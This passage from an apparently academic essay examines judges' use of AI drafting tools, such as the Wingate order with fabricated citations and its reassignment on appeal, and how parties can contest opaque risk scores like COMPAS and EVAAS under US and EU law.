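Wingate explained the errors only after Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him to. Grassley (2025) listed the errors in a letter that the *Magnolia Tribune* published, and noted how quickly the court had granted the state's motion to correct them. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. He said somebody had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. He had withdrawn the order from public view so that nobody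 would cite it, and the clerk's office would keep a copy. He added that in future a second law clerk would review every draft, and staff would attach a printout of each cited case.

Wingate's letter gives the court's account of a failure in checking, but it does not include the clerk's prompts or Perplexity's replies. Wingate did not say whether he knew about the tool when the order went out. He explained that by "clerical" he meant the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information, not from errors in the core legal reasoning or the result.

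That explanation is awkward. In the original order, the declarations of four people appeared to be part of the evidence for blocking a state law. If the declarations affected the decision, the judge needed to reconsider it once they were gone. Otherwise, the order misstated his grounds and was unfaithful in the same way as a misleading explanation of a risk score. Perhaps Wingate did reconsider and found within a day that the remaining evidence was enough, but he didn't say so in the letter.

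The appeal concerned a later preliminary injunction against the same law, which would last longer than the first order, but the first order dominated the discussion. In August 2026 the appeal court's clerk warned the lawyers to be ready to argue about moving the case to another judge, News From The States reported. Legaltech Monitor's *5th Circuit Weighs Reassignment After Judge Used AI to Draft Ruling* (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith asked at the hearing whether anyone could be confident that the nonexistent names and statements had not affected Wingate's "ultimate reasoning".

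On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, lifted the injunction and ordered a new judge for the case. The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, although the correction was meant to remove such errors. According to Robinson, a local news site had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025.

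Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes from Smith's scathing opinion, in which he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. One of the other two judges joined the whole opinion, but Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

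The fabrications destroyed trust in the judge, so a new judge would now look at the case. The ruling did not declare AI-written reasons void. Smith also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, and an appeal court can correct such errors without asking who made them. The appeal court relied on Wingate's letter to explain how the false statements got into the order, and never traced this itself. It could compare the two versions of the order only because the state had attached the original to a later motion, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have it.

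### Are sound reasons enough?

Judges who say yes can point out that an appeal court has always read the reasons, compared them with the evidence and the law, and asked whether they support the result. On this view, the judge who signs the reasons takes responsibility for them. Even if a machine helped write them, good reasons give the losing party what the law promises, and the court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad.

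The cases give this view considerable support. The false statements about the footage, the precedents and the parties can be found by reading the text or comparing it with the file. In all three disputes, a court that reviewed content strictly would have had ample evidence without needing anyone to confess.

Its weak point is an assumption about effort. Reasons used to be hard to write without thinking about the case, so a convincing set of them was also evidence that a judge had done some thinking. Suppose judges consider 80 of every 100 cases properly and skim the other 20. Nine in ten of the properly considered cases end in reasons that satisfy an appeal court. Only three in ten of the skimmed ones do, because bluffing is difficult. The appeal court then accepts

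72 + 6 = 78 judgments,

of which about 8% come from judges who skimmed. Now give the skimmers a language model that can produce satisfactory reasons nine times in ten. The court accepts

72 + 18 = 90 judgments,

and 20% of them come from judges who skimmed, exactly the share it started with. Before, reading the reasons caught 14 of the 20 skimmed cases. Now it catches two. The figures are invented, and the real ones could be milder. But the appeal judges would be applying the same test as before, as carefully as before, and it would have stopped telling them whether anybody had thought about the case.

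The 18 judgments contain good reasons. When the law and the facts allow only one answer, a sound argument for that answer is all anyone needs, so the parties lose nothing. They do lose something in cases like Person A's, where respectable reasons exist for either result, because the law gives the choice between them to a judge.

The courts largely agree that a machine should not decide a case. Chubut's highest court called AI a support tool and "never" an independent source of decisions, and Opperman would have found a violation if a machine had decided. The courts disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether one did. The judges in Esquel put the risk of not knowing on the state, which employs the judge and could have kept a record, while the highest court put it on the defendant, who could not have kept one.

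Neither default looks right for every case. Under the first, a trivial use of a writing aid could undo an otherwise fair trial, which would be very hard on victims and witnesses. It might also encourage judges to hide their use of such tools, since a judge who deletes the line that reveals it is safe. The second makes the rule about human control impossible to enforce on appeal.

The Canadian *Teskey* case suggests a middle course. The Supreme Court there needed a fact that anyone could see, the long delay before the written reasons, to doubt that they were the real ones. A leftover line from a chatbot and a citation to a case that nobody can find are facts of the same sort. On that approach, the line in Payalef's judgment would have obliged the appeal court to look harder at part IV, though it would not have voided the judgment automatically. The untrue statement about the video would also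 have counted for more than it did.

Closer scrutiny is of little use if the court cannot find out how the reasons were written. Opperman was surely right not to phone the acting judge privately. A written statement would avoid the problem with a private call, because both parties could see and dispute it, but a judge explaining his own embarrassing judgment has a motive to remember it favourably. A saved conversation with the model would be better evidence. It would show what Zacchino most wanted to know, which was whether the user had asked "is this evidence admissible?" or "please shorten my section on why this evidence is admissible".

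Chubut's highest court can fairly reply that judges think worse when they expect an audience. Trying out a bad argument on a chatbot is useful, but a judge may stop doing it, or switch to his own phone, if the defence can read the exchange later. A court could partly address this by opening such records only when the judgment itself gives strong grounds for doubt, and then only for the disputed passage.

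### When the appeal court can decide for itself

Much depends on the kind of appeal. The three judges in Johannesburg had the documents and the power to decide the mother's application again, so the father got a decision from humans who had plainly thought about it. After that, it hardly mattered to him whether a machine had written the earlier reasons, though it still mattered for the acting judge's career.

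Appeal judges have less room to answer a party's objections themselves in a criminal case. In Esquel, Zacchino thought that if he and his colleagues answered the defence's objections, they would be the first judges to do so, and Payalef would lose his right to have a second court check the answer. The trial judge had signed an answer, which could count as a first decision, but the dispute was about whether he had really made it.

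An appeal court usually defers to the trial judge on whether a witness was believable, because the judge saw the witness testify. That deference makes sense only if the finding came from the judge's own impression. A model can generate the sentence "the alibi witnesses were vague and contradicted one another" without having observed their testimony. If an appeal court has concrete reason to think that a model supplied such a finding, it should not defer to it. It may then have to order a new hearing, unless a recording lets it assess the witnesses for itself.

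Part IV of Payalef's judgment was at the easier end of this range, because whether missing police records make footage inadmissible is largely a legal question, which an appeal court can answer about as well as a trial judge. So the highest court was probably right to send the objections back for a decision on their merits. Its reasoning would be much harder to defend if the pasted section had been the one in which the judge rejected the alibi.

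### Isn't this what law clerks are for?

Defenders of judicial drafting with AI compare it with the work of law clerks. Many judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted. The parties don't learn which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and no appeal court asks. The defenders argue that if people accept a recent graduate drafting a judge's reasons, they should accept a language model doing it too.

The comparison shows that who wrote the words can't be what matters. If a judge decides a case after long thought and lets a clerk write it up, the written reasons are as faithful to the judge's thinking as most. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said publicly that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment and found it "jolly useful". Opperman, in the opinion published with Wright's, saw nothing wrong with this, because Birss treated the summary as research and remained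 responsible for checking it.

The comparison with clerks works less well as a defence of handing over the reasoning, because not every legal system accepts what American judges do with clerks. Chubut's code of procedure forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to subordinate staff and invalidates the result, so a judge in Esquel who used this defence would be admitting to something the code also prohibits. Zacchino considered whether a human assistant had written the line in Payalef's judgment, which he thought would have been more serious than using a chatbot. He dismissed the idea because the judge had no such assistant and the bland Spanish, with no regional character, sounded machine-written.

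Clerks also differ from models in ways that affect review. A clerk can remember what the judge asked for and testify about it if necessary. Clerks make mistakes that other lawyers recognise, such as citing the wrong *Knoop v Gupta* judgment. They seldom invent a case and its citation, as a model can, so a judge who has spent years correcting clerks may not look for this. However, a conversation with a model can leave an exact record of the instructions, which most conversations in a judge's office do not. This would be an advantage of using a model if courts kept the records.

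In the Mississippi case, the comparison fails for a simpler reason. Judge Wingate's clerk used a model, which put the judge two steps from the text that went out in his name. Each step could look like ordinary supervised drafting to the person above it. The clerk might assume that the judge would check the facts, while the judge might assume that the clerk's draft was based on the case file. Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct. This fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although here the person with the most authority also lost the case.

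Liu's experiments with Chinese judges tentatively suggest that writing reasons makes judges think again. If so, a judge who leaves the writing to a clerk may lose that benefit too. The use of clerks would then be a poor standard to measure a new tool against, and perhaps appeal courts should have worried more about clerks before such tools arrived.

### The judgments that contain no slip

All three disputes came to light because somebody was careless. Estefanía wrote that she and her colleagues would never have discovered the use of AI without the leftover line, and Zacchino wrote that it would have remained conjecture. In Johannesburg, the sign was a nonexistent case that named a car maker. In Mississippi, it was a list of plaintiffs who were not parties to the suit. If a judge had let a model decide the same questions but had proofread the draft, an appeal court would have found no sign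 of it.

The number of reported cases is almost no guide to how often judges let AI do their reasoning. Suppose a model did the real reasoning in 1,000 judgments, 2% of them contained an obvious trace, and half of the losing parties in those cases noticed it and appealed. That would make ten reported cases. If judges became twice as careful about deleting traces, there would be only five, even though a model had still done the reasoning in 1,000 judgments. Opperman searched for decisions in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had handed the reasoning or the outcome to AI, and found none. Estefanía also looked for an earlier case like hers without success. Their searches show that courts have little experience with the question, but not that judges rarely use AI this way.

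The known cases are also unrepresentative in a way that favors the content-only view. They came to light through falsehoods and blunders, so a court could condemn the reasons without deciding whether the problem was their quality or their doubtful origin. The real test would be a judgment with excellent reasons that the judge demonstrably did not think through, and nobody has yet had to rule on one. Checking software will probably catch more invented citations before a judge signs, and Wingate's office already used a citation checker with AI in it. Such tools remove the errors that reveal delegation without reducing the delegation itself.

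Without a record of how a decision was written, a judge can also be wrongly suspected of misusing AI. In February 2026 another Fifth Circuit judge, Edith Jones, used a footnote in an election case to question whether the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had improperly used AI. Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* argues that the article Jones cited did not support the insinuation. Zeller is a corporate lawyer writing on a technology company's blog, and this is only one side of the dispute. But if Zeller is right, Rodriguez faces a published hint of misconduct with no obvious way to prove that he did his own thinking. Payalef had a similar problem, since he could hardly prove that his judge had relied on something other than the judge's own thinking.

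## How can a party contest a result it cannot trace?

Payalef could point to a leftover line in his judgment, but a printed risk label contains no such clue to how it was produced. A party who wants to contest the label must first find that out, often from people who have no duty to tell them.

### What Person A would have to know

Suppose that Person A, the 22-year-old in the invented bail example, never missed a hearing. A clerk copied the missed hearing into A's record from the record of someone with the same name. Without that entry, A's label would be moderate instead of high.

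To get that far, A has to know that the court used a score and has to see the recorded answers. A can then tell the judge that one of them is false. But the judge may reasonably ask whether it matters, and A can't say without knowing that a missed hearing counts, that it adds two points and that "high" begins at 5. The same false entry affects other defendants differently:

| Facts on file, including the false missed hearing | Recorded total | Correct total | Label |
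|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing only | 2 | 0 | Stays low |
| Pending charge and missed hearing | 3 | 1 | Moderate becomes low |
| Under 23, pending charge and missed hearing (Person A) | 5 | 3 | High becomes moderate |
| All four facts | 7 | 5 | Stays high |

A judge who disregards a wrong entry may therefore be right, but nobody in the courtroom can tell which row applies without knowing the points and the cut-offs.

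A party also needs time and help to contest a result. A lawyer could redo the addition behind a points-based score even in a three-minute bail hearing, but could not test a machine-learned model in that time, because testing it might take an expert days.

A result can also be wrong when every answer on a person's form is correct, as could happen when the Dutch probation services ran OxRec with swapped formulas. To catch such an error, a party needs the formula and someone willing to recalculate the score. To show that the formula itself predicts badly, a party needs outcomes from many people, because one person's conduct can't refute a probability. Even if a defendant comes to every hearing, a 40% risk of missing one may still have been a good estimate.

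### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez worked out more of this than most people could, from inside a maximum-security prison. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). At sixteen he took part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later he had taken college classes, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. New York's parole board refused to release him in July 2016, and one of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

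New York's version of COMPAS took prison conduct into account twice, through the official disciplinary record and through question 19. That question asked whether the prisoner appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the staff member completing the form had ticked yes.

Rodríguez could see that answer but not its weight, so he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then, when staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer from yes to no, the prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

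This comparison was close to the one-input test that researchers can run on a black box. It was good evidence, though it didn't prove what Rodríguez's own score would have been, since a formula can give the same answer more weight for one person than for another. It convinced the coordinator responsible for his assessment, who wrote to him in September that the answer should be changed and that the board should not see the original again.

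Nobody ran a new assessment. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance. When he went back before the board in January 2017, he had the same high score, but the board released him.

Wexler is an advocate who argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. Her account of the case relies heavily on Rodríguez, and the board might have refused him in July even with a low score. Still, for months nobody corrected an error that staff had acknowledged. A party who knows about a mistake, and even proves that it matters, gains little unless somebody has a duty to fix it.

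Staff could have fixed this error by changing the answer, running the program again and giving Rodríguez the new score. A rerun shows whether an error affects the score without revealing the formula. A company might still object to unlimited reruns, because many reruns together can reveal it. With the invented bail score, anyone who saw the totals could work out all four weights by changing one fact at a time.

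But reruns would not reveal a bad formula, and they can't settle an answer that is a matter of opinion. Rodríguez noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had a "no" for question 19. But if a staff member had insisted that Rodríguez's own issues were "notable", it would have been hard to prove them wrong.

The secrecy continued after his case. In a 2023 op-ed described in Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023), the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency around COMPAS Re-entry, the version New York's parole board was using. According to Brenner (2020), some states instead use transparent arithmetic scores for parole decisions.

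### Is it enough to check the answers?

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy itself in court, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on it. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

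Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, but that COMPAS compares people with groups. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin judges thought his position was different because he had received the same COMPAS report as the trial judge, with 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers and use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. The judges acknowledged that he couldn't see how the program calculated the scores.

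Checking the list would have helped Loomis if somebody had recorded 12 arrests instead of 2, but it would not have told him whether the mistake mattered or whether the formula gave arrests a sensible weight. The list covered his criminal history, while the scores also drew partly on other information, such as substance abuse and criminal associates. The trial judge had the same report, which is only partly reassuring because the judge couldn't check the calculation either.

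The court's example shows how hard it is to dispute a score without seeing how it was calculated. Someone who has never committed a violent offence can score medium or high for violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of failure under supervision. Pointing out that they have never hurt anyone may not rebut the score, because the formula may already have taken that into account.

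Secrecy affected the argument about sex even more directly. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with other men. The judges could not establish which was true, but they held that using sex made the scores more accurate and so did not violate his rights. They also required him to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the trial judge had relied on his sex. Even if the formula had added points for being male, Loomis had no way to show how many.

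*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The criticism is persuasive about the formula, but the court had a better reason for rejecting this appeal. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if nobody had mentioned the score. An appeal court has little reason to order a new hearing over a score that did not affect the sentence.

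It is hard to know that a score made no difference to a decision. The magistrates Dhami studied often seemed to misjudge which facts drove their decisions, and a judge can make the same honest mistake about a score. The trial judge in Loomis's case said that the score "reinforced" what the crime and Loomis's record already suggested. But COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted some of the same arrests twice while believing the score was independent evidence.

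The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited future use of COMPAS scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

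That distinction is hard to maintain in a close case. If a score has any weight, it will change the outcome for some defendants, and they need to be able to test it. There is little point in showing a judge a score that never changes the outcome.

Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings to the judge that the company has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The court expected the list of warnings to change as new research appeared.

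The warnings give a judge good reason to be cautious but no precise way to adjust for the problem. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants can't tell whether it overstated a particular defendant's risk, or by how much. One judge might ignore the score and another might give it the same weight as before, and both could say they had heeded the warning.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted trial judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She admitted that her court had not understood the tool. At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's accuracy, but the court refused it over the objection of Abrahamson, who thought the judges "needed all the help" they could get. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court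 declined to hear the case.

### The teachers who could not redo the sum

Teachers in Houston had more success. Between 2011 and 2015, their school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the test progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce an index. An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2, a drop in score from −4.00 to −4.02 would lower the index from −2.00 to −2.01 and move the teacher from the second-lowest category to the lowest.

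In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the district could dismiss teachers based on scores calculated by an algorithm. The teachers had received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils whose results counted towards their scores. As in *Loomis*, they could check some of the inputs, but neither they nor the district could recalculate a score. An expert for the teachers, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, tried to recalculate the scores and could not.

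Judge Stephen Smith drew on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director about its methods, but they couldn't order their own tests because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court found this unfair. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position, and in one respect worse off, because people disagree much more about how to measure good teaching than about how to detect cocaine.

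The judge was also troubled that the district would not promptly recalculate a teacher's score when someone found a mistake. The district had told teachers that SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis at considerable cost, and that everyone else's scores might change. A teacher who wanted to be sure of her own score would therefore need the data behind all the others, which makes checking it look harder than rerunning one prisoner's COMPAS form.

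The district argued, much like the state in *Loomis*, that the score was only one factor. Smith didn't accept this, because the district had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that target, losing only a fifth to a quarter of them each year, but the policy made it hard to believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the score. In *Loomis*, the evidence on this point was mostly the trial judge's own account of his reasoning.

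Smith's remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS could keep its formula secret, but if the secrecy made a fair challenge impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores for such decisions. It seems sensible to put the pressure on the district, since public bodies can choose what they buy.

The decision was narrower than its language suggests. Smith let the teachers' claim about fair procedure proceed but rejected their other constitutional claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure. The remaining claim never went to trial. The district settled in October 2017, and American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers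 published a statement saying that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard Smith had described.

Smith's court also noted that the score in *Loomis* had not determined the sentence, so the two decisions do not directly contradict each other. They do differ on whether checking one's own data is a fair substitute for checking the calculation, and Smith's answer is better. Confirming that SAS used the correct list of pupils does not show whether its calculation was correct.

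### Nitrogen and property tax

Dutch courts have gone further in disputes about farms and buildings. In 2017 an environmental group was fighting permits for livestock farms near protected peatland. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018) describes how AERIUS, the software for the government's national programme on nitrogen pollution, made partly automated decisions possible. Whether a farm needed a permit could depend on the software's result. For farms already operating before 2015, the threshold was 1 mole of nitrogen per hectare per year.

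The Raad van State (2017), the Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, ruled that parties must be able to challenge the choices, data and assumptions behind these decisions. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had overlooked this part of the ruling.

The same case shows why a party needs to see the assumptions behind a calculation as well as inputs such as a farm's recorded number of cows. The programme's estimate of how much new pollution nature could bear included the benefits of restoration work that nobody had yet carried out. The environmental group objected that these benefits were uncertain and might take years to appear. The Dutch judges thought it plausible that some such measures could count, but they were unsure enough to ask the EU's Court of Justice.

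In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same idea to automated property valuations, which determine how much tax an owner pays. The case law has since raised the question of what to do with a number that nobody can justify. An advocate general, who advises that court, addressed this question in an opinion from the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), in a dispute involving a building's residual value, the part of its value assumed to remain at the end of its useful life.

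Suppose a building would cost €1 million to replace, is halfway through its life and loses value evenly. It is worth €600,000 now if 20% of its value will remain at the end of its life, but €500,000 if nothing will. The advocate general suggested looking for a verifiable way to derive this residual value from market data. If there isn't one, he thought it might be time to give up and set it at zero.

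Courts could exclude from a risk score any question whose weight nobody can justify. The score might predict slightly less well, but the people it affects could argue about everything that remained.

These disputes were between citizens and public authorities, and judges can demand information from the government more readily than from a private vendor. A study by the Council of State, *Digitalisering, wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak*, examines whether existing administrative law is enough for judges to review algorithmic decisions. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation with a person's ability to contest the result. Still, a Dutch property owner has a clearer right to question a calculation than Loomis had at his sentencing.

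### What defence lawyers run into

A party's right to contest a result helps only if their lawyer can use it. In 2024 Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi published interviews with 17 people in American public defence about forensic software, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The interviewees had trouble finding experts and learning how the software was built and used. They also had to overcome judges and jurors who took the results at face value. More disclosure would help defenders learn how the software works, but they would gain little from the full code without an expert.

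The rules for getting information can be circular. Wexler explains that a defendant who wants evidence held by someone else usually has to show that it is likely to be relevant, and sometimes that it could be necessary to the defence. This is hard to show for someone who hasn't seen the evidence. Payalef faced the same problem in Chubut.

Michael Robinson faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania when he asked for the code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked his DNA to a bandanna found near two murders. The judge refused, partly because the developer might decline to testify if the code had to be disclosed, which would seriously weaken the prosecution's case. The jury still acquitted Robinson in 2017, but another defendant without access to the code might be convicted. In 2021, however, a New Jersey appeal court granted the defence in another case access to TrueAllele's code under a confidentiality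 order.

Access to a program's code can help a party contest its result. After a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of a DNA program it had developed itself, experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. TrueAllele's main rival lets defendants see its code under a confidentiality order. This has evidently not ruined its business, since Washington Monthly reports that it claims 54% of the American market.

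Professionals disagree about what they need before they can trust such programs. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed three people from each of five groups: judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, laboratory managers and scholars. They wanted to learn whether trust requires access to the source code, and whether courtroom argument is a sufficient check or regulators should step in. They describe a field divided between people who welcome algorithms as more rigorous and people who fear that nobody can properly question them. All the interviewees were already active in forensic policy or practice, so an ordinary trial judge may have thought about these questions much less.

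They also cite an earlier survey of fingerprint examiners, many of whom opposed giving their conclusions as probabilities. One of the most common worries was that defence lawyers would use or misuse the figures to create reasonable doubt. Some misuse is likely, but raising reasonable doubt is a defence lawyer's job, and stating the uncertainty gives the lawyer something to question.

Contesting a risk score is only partly like contesting forensic software. A DNA program makes a claim about a past event, which other evidence may contradict, and a trial can last for weeks. A bail score is a forecast, and the hearing may be over in minutes. But the bail score's formula is usually much simpler, so a defence lawyer with a published points table needs far less help than one with the code for a DNA program.

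### Feeling heard and getting the error fixed

People care about having their say even when it can't change anything. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students work targets. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no say did.

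Experiments with algorithmic decisions have had less consistent results. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people and found that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight made no clear difference. But in a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal, and none made the system seem fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. People used their appeals to object to the rules and the use of automation as well as the decision, so a form for correcting one decision may have left much of what bothered them unaddressed.

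The kind of review seems to matter. In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them reviewed. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to take part, and some explained that they wanted the reviewer to understand their situation fully and accurately.

Explanations affect perceived fairness less than one might expect. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) gave people invented cases that all ended badly, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, with different styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly to people who could compare several, but someone who receives a real decision normally sees only one.

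Binns and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the explanations conveyed how a model actually worked. They warn that a style of explanation could make a decision seem fairer by exploiting people's biases. A court that judged its procedures by satisfaction alone could mistake that appearance for fairness.

Suppose 100 defendants each have a missed hearing wrongly recorded on file. One court gives each of them five minutes with a patient judge who can't see the points that make up the score. Afterwards, 80 feel fairly treated, but only 10 get a corrected score. In another court, a clerk checks every entry against the original record and corrects 90 scores, but only 50 defendants feel fairly treated, because nobody spoke to them. The first court would do better in a survey, although the second corrected nine times as many scores. These figures are invented, and the experiments described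 here can't provide real ones because they measured what people thought of a procedure, not how many mistakes it corrected.

A court can do both and has good reason to, because a clerk can find an entry that belongs to someone else but may need A to explain a hearing that A did miss.

Rodríguez got a chance to be heard at his second parole hearing, but his score was not corrected. He remembers that the hearing began like a trial about the robbery, and then a commissioner remarked that he had been sixteen, was still young and could rebuild his life. He had told the commissioners that the misconduct score did not represent who he was, and they released him. His release did not help the next prisoner with a wrong "yes" to question 19, who would still have to find someone with a nearly identical form.

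## What do laws and court rules require to be disclosed?

Glenn Rodríguez had to work out the effect of question 19 from other prisoners' forms because nobody had a duty to tell him its weight. European law now creates some duties of that kind, and several courts have written rules for judges who use language models. Most of these rules address secrecy. Some are also meant to make a calculation understandable, but very few give anyone a way to check that an explanation accurately reflects how the result was reached.

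### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Whoever makes such a decision must give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. A company that only calculates scores could argue that this duty fell on somebody else.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret the facts it had used and their weights. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. But a bank that receives only the finished score can't explain how it was calculated. Under that argument, nobody had to give the woman the explanation she was entitled to.

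The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled in *SCHUFA* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the company that has the formula.

Courts divide the work similarly when a vendor calculates a risk score and a judge decides, but the ruling probably would not help a defendant. Commissioners in Dane County rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so a vendor could fairly deny that they drew strongly on its score. A defendant's claim to an explanation therefore weakens as judges depart from the score more often, even if the score determined the outcome of that defendant's case.

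Criminal courts and police fall under a separate EU directive from 2016, not the GDPR. Like the GDPR, the directive restricts decisions made by computer alone, but its right of access to one's data does not include information about the logic behind those decisions. Unless national law adds such a right, someone facing detention may be entitled to less of an explanation than someone applying for a mobile phone contract.

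### The phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain concerned a phone contract worth about €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned a customer down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer demanded an explanation, but the information they eventually received seemed to describe somebody with good credit, so it could hardly have been the basis for the refusal.

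In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A company can't meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either. It may be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

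The ban on sending an unreadable formula addresses incomprehension, and the words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. Most rules don't address both problems. But several statements about what would have changed a result can be true at once, as they were for Person A's hypothetical bail score. The ruling doesn't settle which of these statements a company must give, and none of them would let A's lawyer recalculate the score.

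Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. Austrian law had normally refused access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled out such a blanket refusal.

This procedure would have been an improvement in Eric Loomis's case, where the judges never saw the weights in COMPAS. Someone independent would have examined the formula and could have determined how it treated men. But an authority that examines a secret formula without the person being scored doesn't know that person's life. Rodríguez found the problem with question 19 partly because he knew which of the other men had recently been violent.

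### Passengers and self-learning systems

The same court had taken a harder line in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*. An EU directive lets authorities compare air passengers' booking data with criteria fixed in advance, to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice held that the authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review.

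One of its reasons was that such systems are opaque. If nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The judges also required that a passenger who goes to court, and the court itself, be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, except where this would threaten state security.

Under this ruling, a system can be excluded altogether because it can't be understood. The same reasoning seems to apply equally to someone detained because of a score that no expert can explain. But the ruling interprets a single directive, which refers to criteria fixed in advance, and it applies to systems that keep changing. A developer who trains a risk score once and then freezes it could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it, even though the score may be just as hard to understand.

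### Which court software the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the makers and users of AI systems without waiting for anyone to complain. The heaviest duties apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, including systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give examples of where the line falls:

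| What the software does for a court | High-risk duties? |
|---|---|
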